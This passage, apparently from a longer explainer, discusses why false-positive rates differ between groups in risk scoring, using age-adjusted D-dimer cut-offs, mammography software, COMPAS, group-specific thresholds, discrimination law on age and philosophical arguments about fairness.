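If risk rises with age, an accurate score wrongly flags more old people than young. A poor test can do the same if something harmless that comes with age raises its readings. The false-positive rates may be identical in both cases, but a poor test can often be fixed easily, while a difference in base risk can't.

The two cases differ in whether the same result indicates the same risk in every group. If it does not, the test is faulty for comparisons between groups.

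### A test that misreads age

When a patient might have a clot in the legs or lungs but has no strong signs of one, doctors measure the blood level of D-dimer, a protein fragment released when a clot breaks down. Below 500 µg/L they usually rule out a clot, and at higher levels they order a scan. A false positive therefore means a scan for someone without a clot.

*Diagnostic accuracy of conventional or age adjusted D-dimer cut-off values* (Schouten, Geersing and colleagues, 2013) pooled 13 cohorts with 12,497 such patients. At the usual cut-off, the false-positive rate rose from 33.2% in the youngest patients to 85.3% in those over 80, while sensitivity hardly changed.

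Clots were also more common in older patients, affecting 21.5% of those aged 71 to 80 compared with about 12% of the youngest group. But base risk cannot explain the rise in false positives. A D-dimer result is a measured level, not an estimate of risk, so a fixed cut-off would give every age group the same FPR if people without clots had the same range of levels at every age. Their levels instead rise with age, which *Raising the D-dimer bar* (Fatah, Catella and colleagues, 2025) attributes to blood that clots more readily.

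Other results from the meta-analysis support this. Schouten and colleagues found no link between specificity and the share of patients with clots in each cohort. Their figures also imply that about 15% of the patients over 80 had a clot, a smaller share than in the group aged 71 to 80, yet the FPR was higher in the over-80s. About 17% of the flagged patients over 80 had a clot, compared with 29% in the youngest group. Under Camp's conditions, the PPV should be no lower in the higher-risk group.

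The fix is to raise the cut-off with age. Researchers split an earlier set of patients into ten-year age groups and looked for the highest cut-off in each group that still caught every clot. That cut-off rose by about 100 µg/L per decade, so they set the cut-off for patients over 50 at ten times the patient's age. A 78-year-old needs a scan only if the result is 780 µg/L or more.

| Age | FPR at 500 µg/L | FPR at age × 10 | Extra needless scans avoided per 1,000 patients | Extra clots missed per 1,000 patients |
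|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and under | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 51 to 60 | 42% | 38% | 40 | 1 |
| 61 to 70 | 61% | 51% | 85 | 2 |
| 71 to 80 | 76% | 56% | 155 | 3 |
| Over 80 | 85% | 65% | 175 | 4 |

Specificity in patients over 80 rose to 35.2%, and sensitivity stayed above 97% at every age. By these estimates, about 2% of the patients whose result changed from positive to negative had a clot.

Later trials found even fewer clots among patients between the two cut-offs, who were left untreated and followed for three months. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) describes two trials in patients with a suspected clot in the lung. One of 331 patients between the cut-offs turned out to have a clot in the first trial, and none of 269 in the second. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Deep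 Vein Thrombosis* (Le Gal, Robert-Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial for clots in the leg, with 3,205 patients. None of the 161 patients between the cut-offs had a clot. Among patients aged 75 and over who were eligible for the test, the share with a negative result rose from 8.7% to 26.1%.

None of the three trials used randomisation to compare the new cut-off with the old one. But specialists accept a rule if they can be 95% confident that it misses clots in fewer than 3% of the patients it rules out, and the new cut-off met that standard in all three trials.

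The rule depends on the brand of test. Fatah and colleagues cite an 86-year-old patient with a clot in the lung, whose measured level ranged from 590 to 1,170 µg/L across five brands. With a cut-off of 860 µg/L, the results from some brands would have led doctors to send the patient home.

Base risk does affect where the cut-off should be, but in the opposite direction. The more likely a clot is before the test, the lower the reading that justifies a scan. Some newer rules therefore allow levels up to 1,000 µg/L without a scan in patients with few signs of a clot. These rules avoid more scans than the age rule but miss more clots. In one set of patients that Righini and colleagues describe, 36 of the 414 whose levels were below 1,000 µg/L but above their age-adjusted cut-off had a clot in the lung.

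When base risk alone explains the gap, raising the older group's threshold misses far more cases for each false alarm avoided. In the invented population, old people who score 10% do have a 10% risk. Raising their threshold to 40% would avoid 4,050 false alarms but miss 450 more cases, or one for every nine false alarms. By comparison, the D-dimer rule avoids about 44 needless scans for each extra missed clot among patients over 80, even by the meta-analysis's less favourable estimate.

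### An unclear case: mammograms

Many hospitals use software that scores mammograms for signs of cancer. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran one commercial program on the mammograms of 4,855 women, none of whom developed breast cancer in the next two years. Every mammogram the program flagged was therefore a false positive. The odds of a false positive were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 as for women in their fifties, and 0.6 times as high for women in their forties. They were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for white women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women.

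The age pattern could be harmless, since breast cancer becomes more common with age and a calibrated score should flag more healthy older women. It could also come from a fault like the one in the D-dimer test. RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) shows a 59-year-old Black woman's mammogram that the program scored 96 because of calcium in her blood vessels. Nguyen suspects that the data used to train such programs lack diversity. One image cannot show how often this happens, and the study could not test Nguyen's suspicion.

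It is hard to tell a gap caused by base risk from a faulty test using only data from unaffected people, because these data give the FPR but not the number of affected people with the same scores. For example, an auditor who sees only the 8,870 unaffected old people in the invented population would have this problem.

| Score | Unaffected | Affected, if the score is right | Affected, if the true risk is half the score |
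|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,920 | 80 | 40 |
| 10% | 4,050 | 450 | 213 |
| 40% | 900 | 600 | 225 |
| All | 8,870 | 1,130 | 478 |

A calibrated score in a group with a base risk of 11.3% gives an FPR of 55.8% at the 10% threshold. So does a score that reports twice everyone's true risk in a group with a base risk of 5.1%. Only data on the affected people can distinguish the two cases, and Nguyen and colleagues left those people out by design.

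A newer study, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026), includes them. It analysed 24,427 screening mammograms from one American academic centre and compared women who had had breast surgery, women with a biopsy clip (a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample), and everyone else. The software sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk.

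| | Neither | Breast surgery | Biopsy clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| FPR, elevated risk | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| TPR, elevated risk | 49% | 43% | 40% |
| PPV, elevated risk | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

The FPR was more than twice as high in women with previous surgery or a clip as in women with neither. Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, so base risk cannot explain the gap. Among women with an elevated result, 13.6% of those with neither surgery nor a clip had cancer, compared with only about 5% of the others.

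The elevated category covers scores from 75 to 98. Even if the scores of women with surgery or clips clustered near 75, that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their results were also shifted upwards across the three categories. If each category had carried the same risk for everyone, the two groups would have had about 71 cancers between them, but they had 41. Ambinder and colleagues also show mammograms on which the software had marked a clip or an old scar.

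This study doesn't settle what Nguyen and colleagues found. Among women with clips, those with a false positive were about four years older on average than other women without cancer, and 53% of them were white compared with 65% of the others. Ambinder and colleagues say their data cannot explain these differences.

### Calibration near the threshold

It is better to check calibration before comparing a measure such as sensitivity across groups, because calibration shows whether a result means the same thing in each group. Researchers often take any difference in such a measure as evidence of unfairness, a practice that *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) starts with calibration in each racial and ethnic group, then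 examines the AUC, and then error rates at a 5% threshold.

Calibration matters most near the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, giving a score of 60% to someone whose true risk is 40% doesn't change the decision, but giving a score of 10% to someone whose true risk is 6% flags a person who should not have been flagged. Calibration near the threshold can be checked by comparing the share of people affected in each group among those with scores close to it. This comparison needs large samples. Of the 900 young people in the invented population who score 10%, 90 are affected, but in a random sample of that size the share could range from about 8% to 12% by chance.

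The false-positive rate is no substitute for this check. COMPAS has almost equal false-positive rates for women and men, although it overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and this two-point difference persists across the scale. A threshold of 5 therefore flags women who score 5 but not men who score 3, even though their risk is about the same.

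The score is faulty because it ignores sex, even though women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. As with D-dimer, the fault is easy to fix. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a score that included sex would let judges detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because it makes the scores more accurate.

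### Ranking within each group

A score can be calibrated and still contain very little information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which American banks refused loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood and refuses anyone with a 10% or higher risk of default. Of 1,000 applicants from one neighbourhood, half have a 4% risk and half a 20% risk. The bank scores them all at 12% and refuses them all. The score is calibrated because 120 of them would default. If the bank also looked at income and credit history, it could approve the 500 with a 4% risk, and the FPR in that neighbourhood would fall from 100% to 45%.

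Bankers may deliberately use a score that doesn't distinguish between members of a group, but an inexperienced designer can produce one by leaving out a useful predictor. A calibration check would miss this problem, but the AUC within the group reveals it, because a score that is the same for everyone has an AUC of 0.5.

Poor ranking also explains why the age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off still has a higher false-positive rate in older patients. It catches more than 97% of clots in patients over 80, but wrongly flags 65% of those without a clot, compared with 33% of the youngest patients without one. The marker is worse at separating patients with clots from those without in old age, and no choice of cut-off can change that. The mammography software may have the same problem in women with surgery or clips, since it had both a lower TPR and a higher FPR among them. But those two groups had only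 41 cancers, so the difference in TPR could easily be due to chance.

A lower AUC in one group is a reason to look for missing information, but it does not prove that the test is faulty. In the invented population, the score is calibrated for both the young and the old, but its AUC is lower for the young. This is because most young people have the same low risk, so there are few differences in risk for the score to rank.

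Some researchers think it is too narrow to check only how well a test ranks people within each group. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT, an equation for the risk of heart disease and stroke, on the records of 166,088 Americans. The AUC was 0.781 among Hispanic patients and 0.777 among the rest. When they also counted pairs of one patient from inside the group and one from outside it, the figures became 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for the rest. They see this as a disparity that the ordinary AUC does not show.

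But comparing people across groups makes the results depend on base risk again. In the invented population, where the score has no fault, an affected old person outranks an unaffected young person 94% of the time, while an affected young person outranks an unaffected old person only 45% of the time, counting ties as half. The result for PREVENT also depended on the method. When Wang and colleagues ranked patients by who had an event first, the Hispanic patients had the higher figure, 0.841 against 0.775.

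### Error rates at equal risk

Error rates are more informative once an auditor adjusts for differences in risk distribution. Hegarty, Linn and colleagues (2025) argue this for the true-positive rate in *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*. The argument also applies to the false-positive rate because of infra-marginality.

One way to adjust for base risk is to reweight one group until it has the same mix of risks as the other. Epidemiologists do this with age when they compare death rates between countries. In the invented population, 9,000 young people and 4,000 old people have a 2% risk, so each of those old people counts as 2.25 people. Each old person with a 10% risk counts as 0.2 people, and each with a 40% risk as one-fifteenth of a person. The reweighted old group has 870 false positives among 9,690 unaffected people, an FPR of 9.0%,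 which is the same as among the young, so base risk accounts for the whole gap.

Suppose the test now has a fault. Some harmless feature, like the scars on the mammograms, raises the score to 10% for 1,000 of the old people whose true risk is 2%. The other 3,500 old people who score 10% really have that risk.

| Old people | Unadjusted FPR | FPR with the young group's mix of risks |
|---|---|---|
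| Calibrated score | 55.8% | 9.0% |
| Score with the fault | 56.2% | 27.2% |

The fault barely changes the unadjusted rate but triples the adjusted one. It would also be fairly hard to see in a calibration check, because 8.2% of the old people who score 10% would still be affected.

The adjustment works here only because the auditor knows the true risks. An auditor who used the score as the measure of risk would find no gap, since a common threshold treats everyone with the same score alike. The audit therefore needs a separate estimate of risk, based on information the score omits or uses incorrectly, such as a record of past surgery. It also needs people at similar risk in both groups. If very few young people have a 40% risk, the result depends heavily on those few.

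### Errors in the recorded outcome

All three checks compare the score with a recorded outcome. If the record is wrong in a way that differs between groups, a biased score can pass them all.

Reoffending data, for example, record arrests and convictions rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group commit a crime. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, so the records show 100 arrests in the first and 50 in the second. A score trained on these records would put the average risk at 10% in the first group and 5% in the second. It would be perfectly calibrated for arrests, even though both groups have a 20% risk of committing a crime.

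The recorded error rates would be wrong as well. A flagged person who commits a crime and escapes arrest counts as a false positive, and such errors are more common in the group that the police watch less closely. A better model or a larger sample would only reproduce the arrest pattern more accurately.

One partial remedy is to predict an outcome that is recorded more evenly across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by differences in policing. But violent offences are rarer, so a score needs more data to predict them, and a court may also care about other crimes.

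Medical records have a similar weakness, because doctors find more disease where they look for it. In 12 of the 13 D-dimer cohorts in the meta-analysis, not every patient with a negative test had a scan. Researchers counted those who didn't as free of clots if they had no symptoms for three months. In the 2026 trial, doctors chose to scan 185 of the 531 patients whose level was below 500 µg/L, and found 12 clots that the test had missed. Eleven of these were in the smaller veins of the lower leg, and doctors disagree about whether such clots matter. Follow-up of the 531 patients found only one more clot.

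If doctors scanned old people more readily than young people, more clots would appear in old people's records, and their base risk would look higher than it is. An auditor could correct for this by scanning a random sample of patients of every age, whatever their test result. Crime has no equivalent check, because people can usually observe only arrests and convictions.

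## What happens if each group gets its own threshold?

The most direct way to close a gap in false-positive rates is to give each group its own threshold. A clinic could raise the threshold for old people, lower it for young people, or do both. Either change also affects how many cases the clinic misses in that group and how many false alarms it produces in total.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a widely used method for choosing group-specific thresholds. The method changes only the decisions based on the score, so it works even with a commercial score whose formula is secret. The clinic needs only the scores, outcomes and group membership of a sample of people. It can then aim for equal opportunity, which requires the same TPR in every group, or equalised odds, which requires the same TPR and the same FPR. It can also equalise the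 FPR alone.

If many people share a score, hitting a rate exactly usually takes a lottery. Young people in the invented population have only three possible thresholds, with TPRs of 13%, 42% and 100%. To catch exactly 80% of affected young people, the clinic has to flag everyone who scores at least 10%, plus about two-thirds of the 9,000 who score 2%, chosen by lot. With a finely graded score, a threshold alone could come close to any TPR, but equalised odds would generally still need a lottery.

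The table compares the common threshold with three other designs. All four catch about 80% of affected people overall. The last column gives net benefit as a number of cases, with each false alarm subtracting a ninth of a case.

| Design | FPR (young, middle-aged, old) | TPR (young, middle-aged, old) | False positives | Net benefit, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold of 10% | 9%, 27%, 56% | 42%, 76%, 93% | 8,370 | 700 |
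| Equal TPR | 69%, 39%, 41% | 80%, 80%, 80% | About 13,900 | 78 |
| Equal FPR | 45%, 45%, 45% | 65%, 82%, 83% | About 12,600 | 231 |
| Equalised odds | 69%, 69%, 69% | 80%, 80%, 80% | About 19,200 | −509 |

### Equal true-positive rates

To catch 80% of affected people at every age, the clinic has to flag 5,900 young people and 1,100 middle-aged people who score only 2%. It also stops flagging 1,460 of the 4,500 old people who score 10%. False positives rise by two-thirds, even though the clinic finds six fewer cases.

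Differences in FPR between the groups no longer follow base risk. The young now have the highest FPR, although they have the lowest base risk, and the middle-aged and the old have similar FPRs despite a twofold difference in base risk. Once the TPR is fixed within each group, the FPR depends on how well the score separates affected from unaffected people in that group. The AUC is 0.67 for the young, 0.78 for the middle-aged and 0.79 for the old. The old have a slightly higher FPR than the middle-aged despite their slightly higher AUC, because the AUC summarises the whole ROC curve and this design uses only one point on it.

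The extra false alarms arise because the clinic finds more cases among people who score 2% and fewer among people who score 10%. At a score of 2%, there are 49 false alarms for each case found, so finding 140 more cases among the young and middle-aged adds 6,860 false alarms. At a score of 10%, there are only nine for each case, so missing 146 more cases among old people avoids just 1,314.

The same reasoning applies to any calibrated score. If two groups have different thresholds, the clinic can move the thresholds towards each other and find the same number of cases with fewer false positives. A common threshold therefore gives the fewest false positives for any overall TPR.

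### Equal false-positive rates

A clinic that worries mainly about false alarms might equalise the FPR instead. If it still wants to catch about 80% of cases overall, the shared FPR has to be 45%. The rate then falls from 56% to 45% for old people but rises from 9% to 45% for young people. The old group has about 960 fewer false positives, and the other two groups together have about 5,200 more.

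The clinic could avoid the increase by setting the FPR to 30% at every age, which would keep the total at 8,370 false positives. It would then find 1,422 cases instead of 1,630, for an overall TPR of 70%. This rule is meant to spare healthy old people from false positives, but the clinic would miss 255 more cases among the old and find only 47 more among everyone else.

### Equalised odds

Equalised odds requires every group to be at the same point on the ROC plot. Hardt and colleagues show that a system can reach any point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal by randomising some decisions. But if the curve is concave, as all three are here, neither thresholds nor randomising can reach a point above it. The group with the lowest curve therefore determines the lowest FPR that all groups can share at a given TPR. At a TPR of 80%, that group is the young, and the FPR is 69%.

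The clinic then has to make its decisions about the other groups worse on purpose. For old people, it could flag 92% of those who score 40% and 66% of everyone else, whether they score 2% or 10%. About 114 old people with a 40% risk would get no follow-up, while about 2,600 with a 2% risk would get it. If finding one case justifies nine false alarms, equalised odds at this TPR is worse for the population as a whole than flagging no one.

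A lower target does less harm. If every group had the TPR of 42% and FPR of 9% that the young group has under the common threshold, the clinic would find 851 cases with about 2,500 false positives. But with a common threshold of 40%, it would find almost as many cases, 840, with half as many false positives.

Some critics object to the lottery itself. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) considers a bank that gives every applicant between two thresholds the same chance of a loan. Within that range, a better score does not improve an applicant's chance, but at either threshold a tiny difference in score changes it sharply. Some applicants also have a chance of approval that nobody in the other group can get.

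Equalised odds still leaves the groups with different PPVs. In the invented population, at a TPR of 80%, only 3.6% of flagged young people are affected, compared with 13% of flagged old people. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) starts with error rates equalised by a lottery and argues that changing the stakes of the decision can remove the remaining difference. This argument depends on people changing their behaviour when the consequences change. Borrowers might plausibly do so, but patients cannot change whether they have cancer in response to a screening policy.

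### Evidence from lending

Hardt and colleagues estimated what the designs would cost an American lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for people in four racial and ethnic groups. They assumed that lending is profitable at any score where at least 82% of people do not default. In their study, a "positive" is someone who repays. If we instead count defaulters as affected and refusals as flags, as elsewhere in this subject, their version of equal opportunity equalises the FPR.

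| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Common threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal refusal rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates among all applicants | 69.8% |

The maximum comes from giving each group the threshold at which 82% of its members repay. A common threshold would achieve 100% of that maximum if each score corresponded to the same repayment rate in every group, so the 0.7% shortfall suggests a small difference in calibration.

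Equalised odds costs this lender nearly three times as much profit as equal refusal rates does. The score predicts default best for white people, and under equalised odds the lender cannot use that extra accuracy. The lender also becomes more cautious, so reliable borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues defend these costs as an incentive. Under a common threshold, a small group whose risk the score predicts poorly is harmed by the errors, and the lender has little reason to collect better data about it. Under their rules, the lender loses money until it improves its predictions. They still recommend collecting better data first, and adjusting the thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

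The incentive argument is stronger for loans than for medical screening. A lender that relaxes its threshold for one group loses money, but the extra approvals benefit many of the people who receive them. When a clinic lowers its threshold for the young to equalise the true-positive rate, false positives among them rise from 870 to about 6,650. The clinic pays for the follow-up tests, but healthy young people have to undergo them.

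Equalizing false-positive rates can have little effect on a model's overall performance when the groups are similar. Fan and colleagues tested their version of the Neyman–Pearson method on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, 6,636 of whom defaulted. They allowed a model to miss at most 10% of defaulters and limited the difference between men's and women's false-positive rates to five percentage points. Their method first finds thresholds strict enough to meet the 10% limit, then tightens them until the gap is very likely to be within five points.

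With only the cap on missed defaulters, the gap averaged 5.0 points and exceeded the limit in 46% of 1,000 repetitions. Two versions of the new method cut the average gap to 2.2 and 2.5 points, and the gap exceeded the limit in less than 5% of repetitions. One version raised the overall FPR from 70.1% to 71.9%, and the other left it unchanged. The FPR was high mostly because of the cap. An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, wrongly refused only 6% of reliable customers but missed 63% of defaulters.

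In a constructed example from the same paper, the groups differ more. The score separates good and bad borrowers well in one group and poorly in the other. A common threshold that approves 10% of defaulters refuses 7% of reliable borrowers in the first group and 32% in the second. If the lender limits this gap to ten percentage points and still approves 10% of defaulters overall, the rates become 21% and 31%. Reliable borrowers in the second group gain almost nothing, and the gap shrinks mainly because the lender refuses three times as many reliable borrowers in the first.

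### Evidence from statin treatment

The medical evidence comes mainly from studies that change the score instead of the threshold. Pfohl and colleagues used American insurance records to predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years in people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had never taken statins. They trained some models normally and others with a penalty for violating equalised odds between groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex. They then calculated the net benefit of prescribing statins at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, which mark intermediate and high risk in American guidelines.

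The ordinary model's TPR and FPR rose with base risk. At each threshold, both were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients. A strong penalty brought the rates together by pulling everyone's predicted risk towards the average, which overstated the risk of low-risk patients and understated that of high-risk patients. Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group at both thresholds, so the penalty did not help even the groups with the worst error rates.

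Most of the loss in net benefit came from miscalibration, and the model's ability to rank patients suffered less. Correcting the thresholds for the miscalibration recovered most of that loss, but the gaps in error rates returned and were sometimes larger than before.

A weak penalty did little or no harm. It improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk in every group. Recalibrating the ordinary model would achieve the same thing, so this improvement is not evidence for equalised odds. In these experiments, no version of the penalty gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model with thresholds corrected for miscalibration.

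The result depends on several assumptions. Pfohl and colleagues assume that a statin reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%, and that treatment does the same harm in every group. They also assume that records are equally accurate for all groups and that there is no shortage of treatment. The last two assumptions are reasonable for a well-recorded disease and a cheap drug, but a specialist clinic with a waiting list could face a different choice.

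### Taking age out of the score

A single threshold can also act as a set of age-specific ones if the clinic first removes age from the score. Engels, Twisk and colleagues (2013) tried this on 32,448 combined tests in *Age independent first trimester screening for Down syndrome*. They divided each woman's final risk by the average risk at her age and applied one threshold to the result.

Suppose a woman is flagged and offered a diagnostic test if her final risk is at least five times the average for her age. If that average is 1 in 1,000, the cut-off is 1 in 200. For an older woman whose age carries a risk of 1 in 100, the cut-off is 1 in 20, so her final risk must be ten times higher before she is offered the test.

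| Mother's age | Odds of a false prediction, compared with the ordinary test |
|---|---|
| 25 and under | 2.12 |
| 36 to 40 | 0.45 |
| 41 to 45 | 0.18 |
| All ages | 0.82 |

False predictions include missed cases, but almost all of the false predictions must be false positives because Down syndrome is so rare. The method therefore reduced the total number of false positives and shifted them from older women to the youngest. It found two extra cases in women under 30 and missed three in women of 36 and over.

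The new method seems to offer a better trade-off than any design in the invented population, with fewer false positives and almost as many cases found. If about 6.7% of women had a false positive on the ordinary test, as in the researchers' earlier data, the new method avoided roughly 370 false positives and found one fewer case. By comparison, raising a common threshold from 1 in 200 should avoid at most about 200 false positives for each case lost, if the score is calibrated.

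The ordinary test may have overestimated the risk of the oldest women, as their low PPV in the earlier data also suggests. If so, the new method partly corrected that error. But the comparison depends on only five cases that crossed the threshold, so chance could also explain the result.

Whether removing a group's influence on a score corrects a fault or introduces one depends on facts that error rates cannot reveal. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary scores:

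- In the first case, a measurement such as a driving record depends on the outcome alone, and the score adds information about group membership to it. Equalised odds removes that addition.
- In the second case, wealth alone determines whether people repay, and the groups differ in wealth. Equalised odds then requires the lender to judge equally wealthy people differently according to their group.

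The scores, outcomes and groups have the same statistical pattern in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the score measures. The Down syndrome test resembles the first case because it combines the mother's age with readings from the pregnancy. But her age is evidence about her risk. If the diagnostic test is equally risky at every age, it is hard to justify offering it to a 25-year-old with a risk of 1 in 200 while withholding it from a 40-year-old with a risk of 1 in 30.

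### When places are limited

Suppose the clinic can no longer follow up everyone it flags and has room for only 2,100 people. It finds the most cases, 840, by taking everyone who scores 40%, of whom 100 are young, 500 are middle-aged and 1,500 are old. Under equal opportunity, it would instead catch 32% of cases at every age. The young would get about 705 places, and the clinic would find 658 cases.

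The loss grows if the score contains less information about one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that equal opportunity can then give most of a scarce resource to the group the score is least informative about. There is no limit to how much worse this can be than choosing the people at highest risk.

Suppose the score gave every young person in the invented population the group's average risk of 3.1%. Under equal opportunity, 70% of the places would go to randomly chosen young people. The clinic would find 298 cases when it could have found 810.

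Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker rule, achievable equal opportunity. It counts only the cases that the clinic could have found in a group by giving that group every place. With 2,100 places and the uninformative score for the young, that number is 65 for the young, 360 for the middle-aged and 660 for the old. The clinic must find the same share of each number, about 45%, which gives 490 cases in total. Under this rule, a clinic with three groups always finds at least a third of the cases it could find without a fairness rule.

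That guarantee is weak, and the rule still gives about 950 of the 2,100 places to the young. But it recovers a good part of the loss and allows for the fact that a clinic cannot treat cases it has no way to find.

A common threshold with a capacity limit leaves little room for fairness adjustments. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested 9,000 combinations of data, models and priorities in which a system could flag at most 25% of people. They varied the weights on missed cases, false alarms and differences in TPR between groups. In 80.8% of the combinations, the capacity limit determined the threshold regardless of the weights.

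Where the weights did matter, a single threshold was a poor way to reduce gaps. On the COMPAS data, raising the weight on equality reduced the average TPR gap from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points but also lowered the overall TPR from 32.5% to 26.2%.

Singh and colleagues also report that equalised odds did no better than choosing people at random. That result probably reflects the version of equalised odds they tested. In the invented population, a clinic that could flag 25% of people would catch 25% of cases by choosing at random, 51% with the best equalised-odds rule and 68% with a common threshold.

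### When groups should have different thresholds

The case for a common threshold depends on each kind of error doing the same harm in every group. If the harm differs between groups, the cost formula itself gives them different thresholds.

Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm for young people, but only 4.5 times as bad for old people because follow-up is twice as dangerous for them. The threshold for old people then rises from 10% to 18%, so the clinic should stop flagging those who score 10%. Their false-positive rate falls from 56% to 10%, almost the same as the 9% among young people.

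The FPRs are nearly equal by coincidence. The clinic accepts 450 more missed cases among old people because follow-up would do them more harm than good, and that reason would still apply if the FPRs had moved further apart. Middle-aged people, for whom follow-up is no more dangerous than for the young, would still have an FPR of 27%.

Groups can also differ in how much they benefit from treatment. Pfohl and colleagues model the statin threshold as proportional to the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of risk it removes. If statins worked half as well in one group, that group's threshold would be 15% when everyone else's was 7.5%. The researchers add that thresholds could reflect the preferences of a group or an individual patient.

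A missed case may also matter more at one age than another, since an earlier heart attack usually takes away more healthy years. This could justify a lower threshold for the young, but it justifies the equal-TPR design only if the difference is very large. Flagging young people who score 2% makes sense only if missing one of their cases is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The same design leaves out some old people who score 10%, which makes sense only if missing one of their cases is at most nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm is equally harmful at every age, missing a young person's case would have to be more than five times as bad as missing an old person's.

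Different thresholds can also correct for a faulty score. Because COMPAS overstates women's risk, thresholds of 7 for women and 5 for men would flag both at nearly the same actual risk. An age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off can likewise make the risk at which patients are flagged more similar across ages, because the same D-dimer level indicates different risk at different ages.

### The law on age

Discrimination laws usually allow more use of age than of race or sex. Singh and colleagues insist on a common threshold partly because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex, a ban that does not cover age. They extend the argument to credit, where US law also has a special rule for age.

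The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally forbid lenders to discriminate by age. But a lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system if the system does not count old age, which Regulation B sets at 62 or over, against an applicant. Such a system may lower a 25-year-old's score for being young, but not a 70-year-old's for being old. Lenders may also favour applicants aged 62 or over, so a more lenient threshold for them is much easier to defend than a stricter one, even if the stricter one would equalise an error rate.

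In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on "patient care decision support tools", which include risk scores and more complex software. The rule forbids health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through these tools on several grounds, including age. By May 2025, the programmes also had to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

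The rule does not ban age as an input. Its protection against age discrimination rests on the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which allows a programme to take age into account where this is reasonable and necessary for its normal operation. A hospital could defend the D-dimer cut-off with trial evidence that it spares older patients needless scans and misses very few clots. A threshold chosen only to equalise a rate would lack that kind of evidence.

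In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 permits different treatment by age if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The Act offers no such general defence for direct discrimination by race or sex. A health service that sets different thresholds by age must therefore show what it wants to achieve and why a less discriminatory method would not achieve it. Financial firms have a wider exemption, but if they use age to assess risk, they must rely on relevant information from a reasonable source.

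The European Union's 2000 employment directive has a similar test, under which the aim must be legitimate and the means "appropriate and necessary". The directive covers work and training, so it would apply to a score for selecting job applicants but not to one for screening patients or approving loans.

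## Is it unfair that unaffected people in a higher-risk group are flagged more often?

In the invented population, an unaffected old woman scores 10% and an unaffected young man scores 2%. The common threshold flags her but not him. She might object that neither of them is affected, yet the clinic flags 56% of unaffected old people and only 9% of unaffected young people. The clinic might answer that her risk was five times his, and that it flags everyone with that risk, whatever their age.

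The woman and the clinic can both appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. She compares herself with people who have the same outcome, and the clinic compares her with people who have the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle supports either kind of measure. Most of the philosophical debate concerns COMPAS and race, but its arguments are general enough to test on these two people.

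### Unequal errors and unequal standards

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that equal predictive values concern what we should believe about a person, while fairness mostly concerns how we act. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies injections for a baby who almost certainly doesn't have rabies, because a missed case would be fatal. Hellman therefore looks for unfairness by comparing the ratio of false-positive rate to miss rate in each group.

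Hellman's invented disease test happens to resemble the clinic example. It wrongly flags 59% of healthy people in one group and misses 9% of the sick, while in the other group it wrongly flags 8% and misses 58%. The clinic's figures are 56% and 7% for the old, and 9% and 58% for the young. Hellman's ratio, the false-positive rate divided by the false-negative rate, is therefore 7.9 for the old and 0.15 for the young, a fiftyfold difference.

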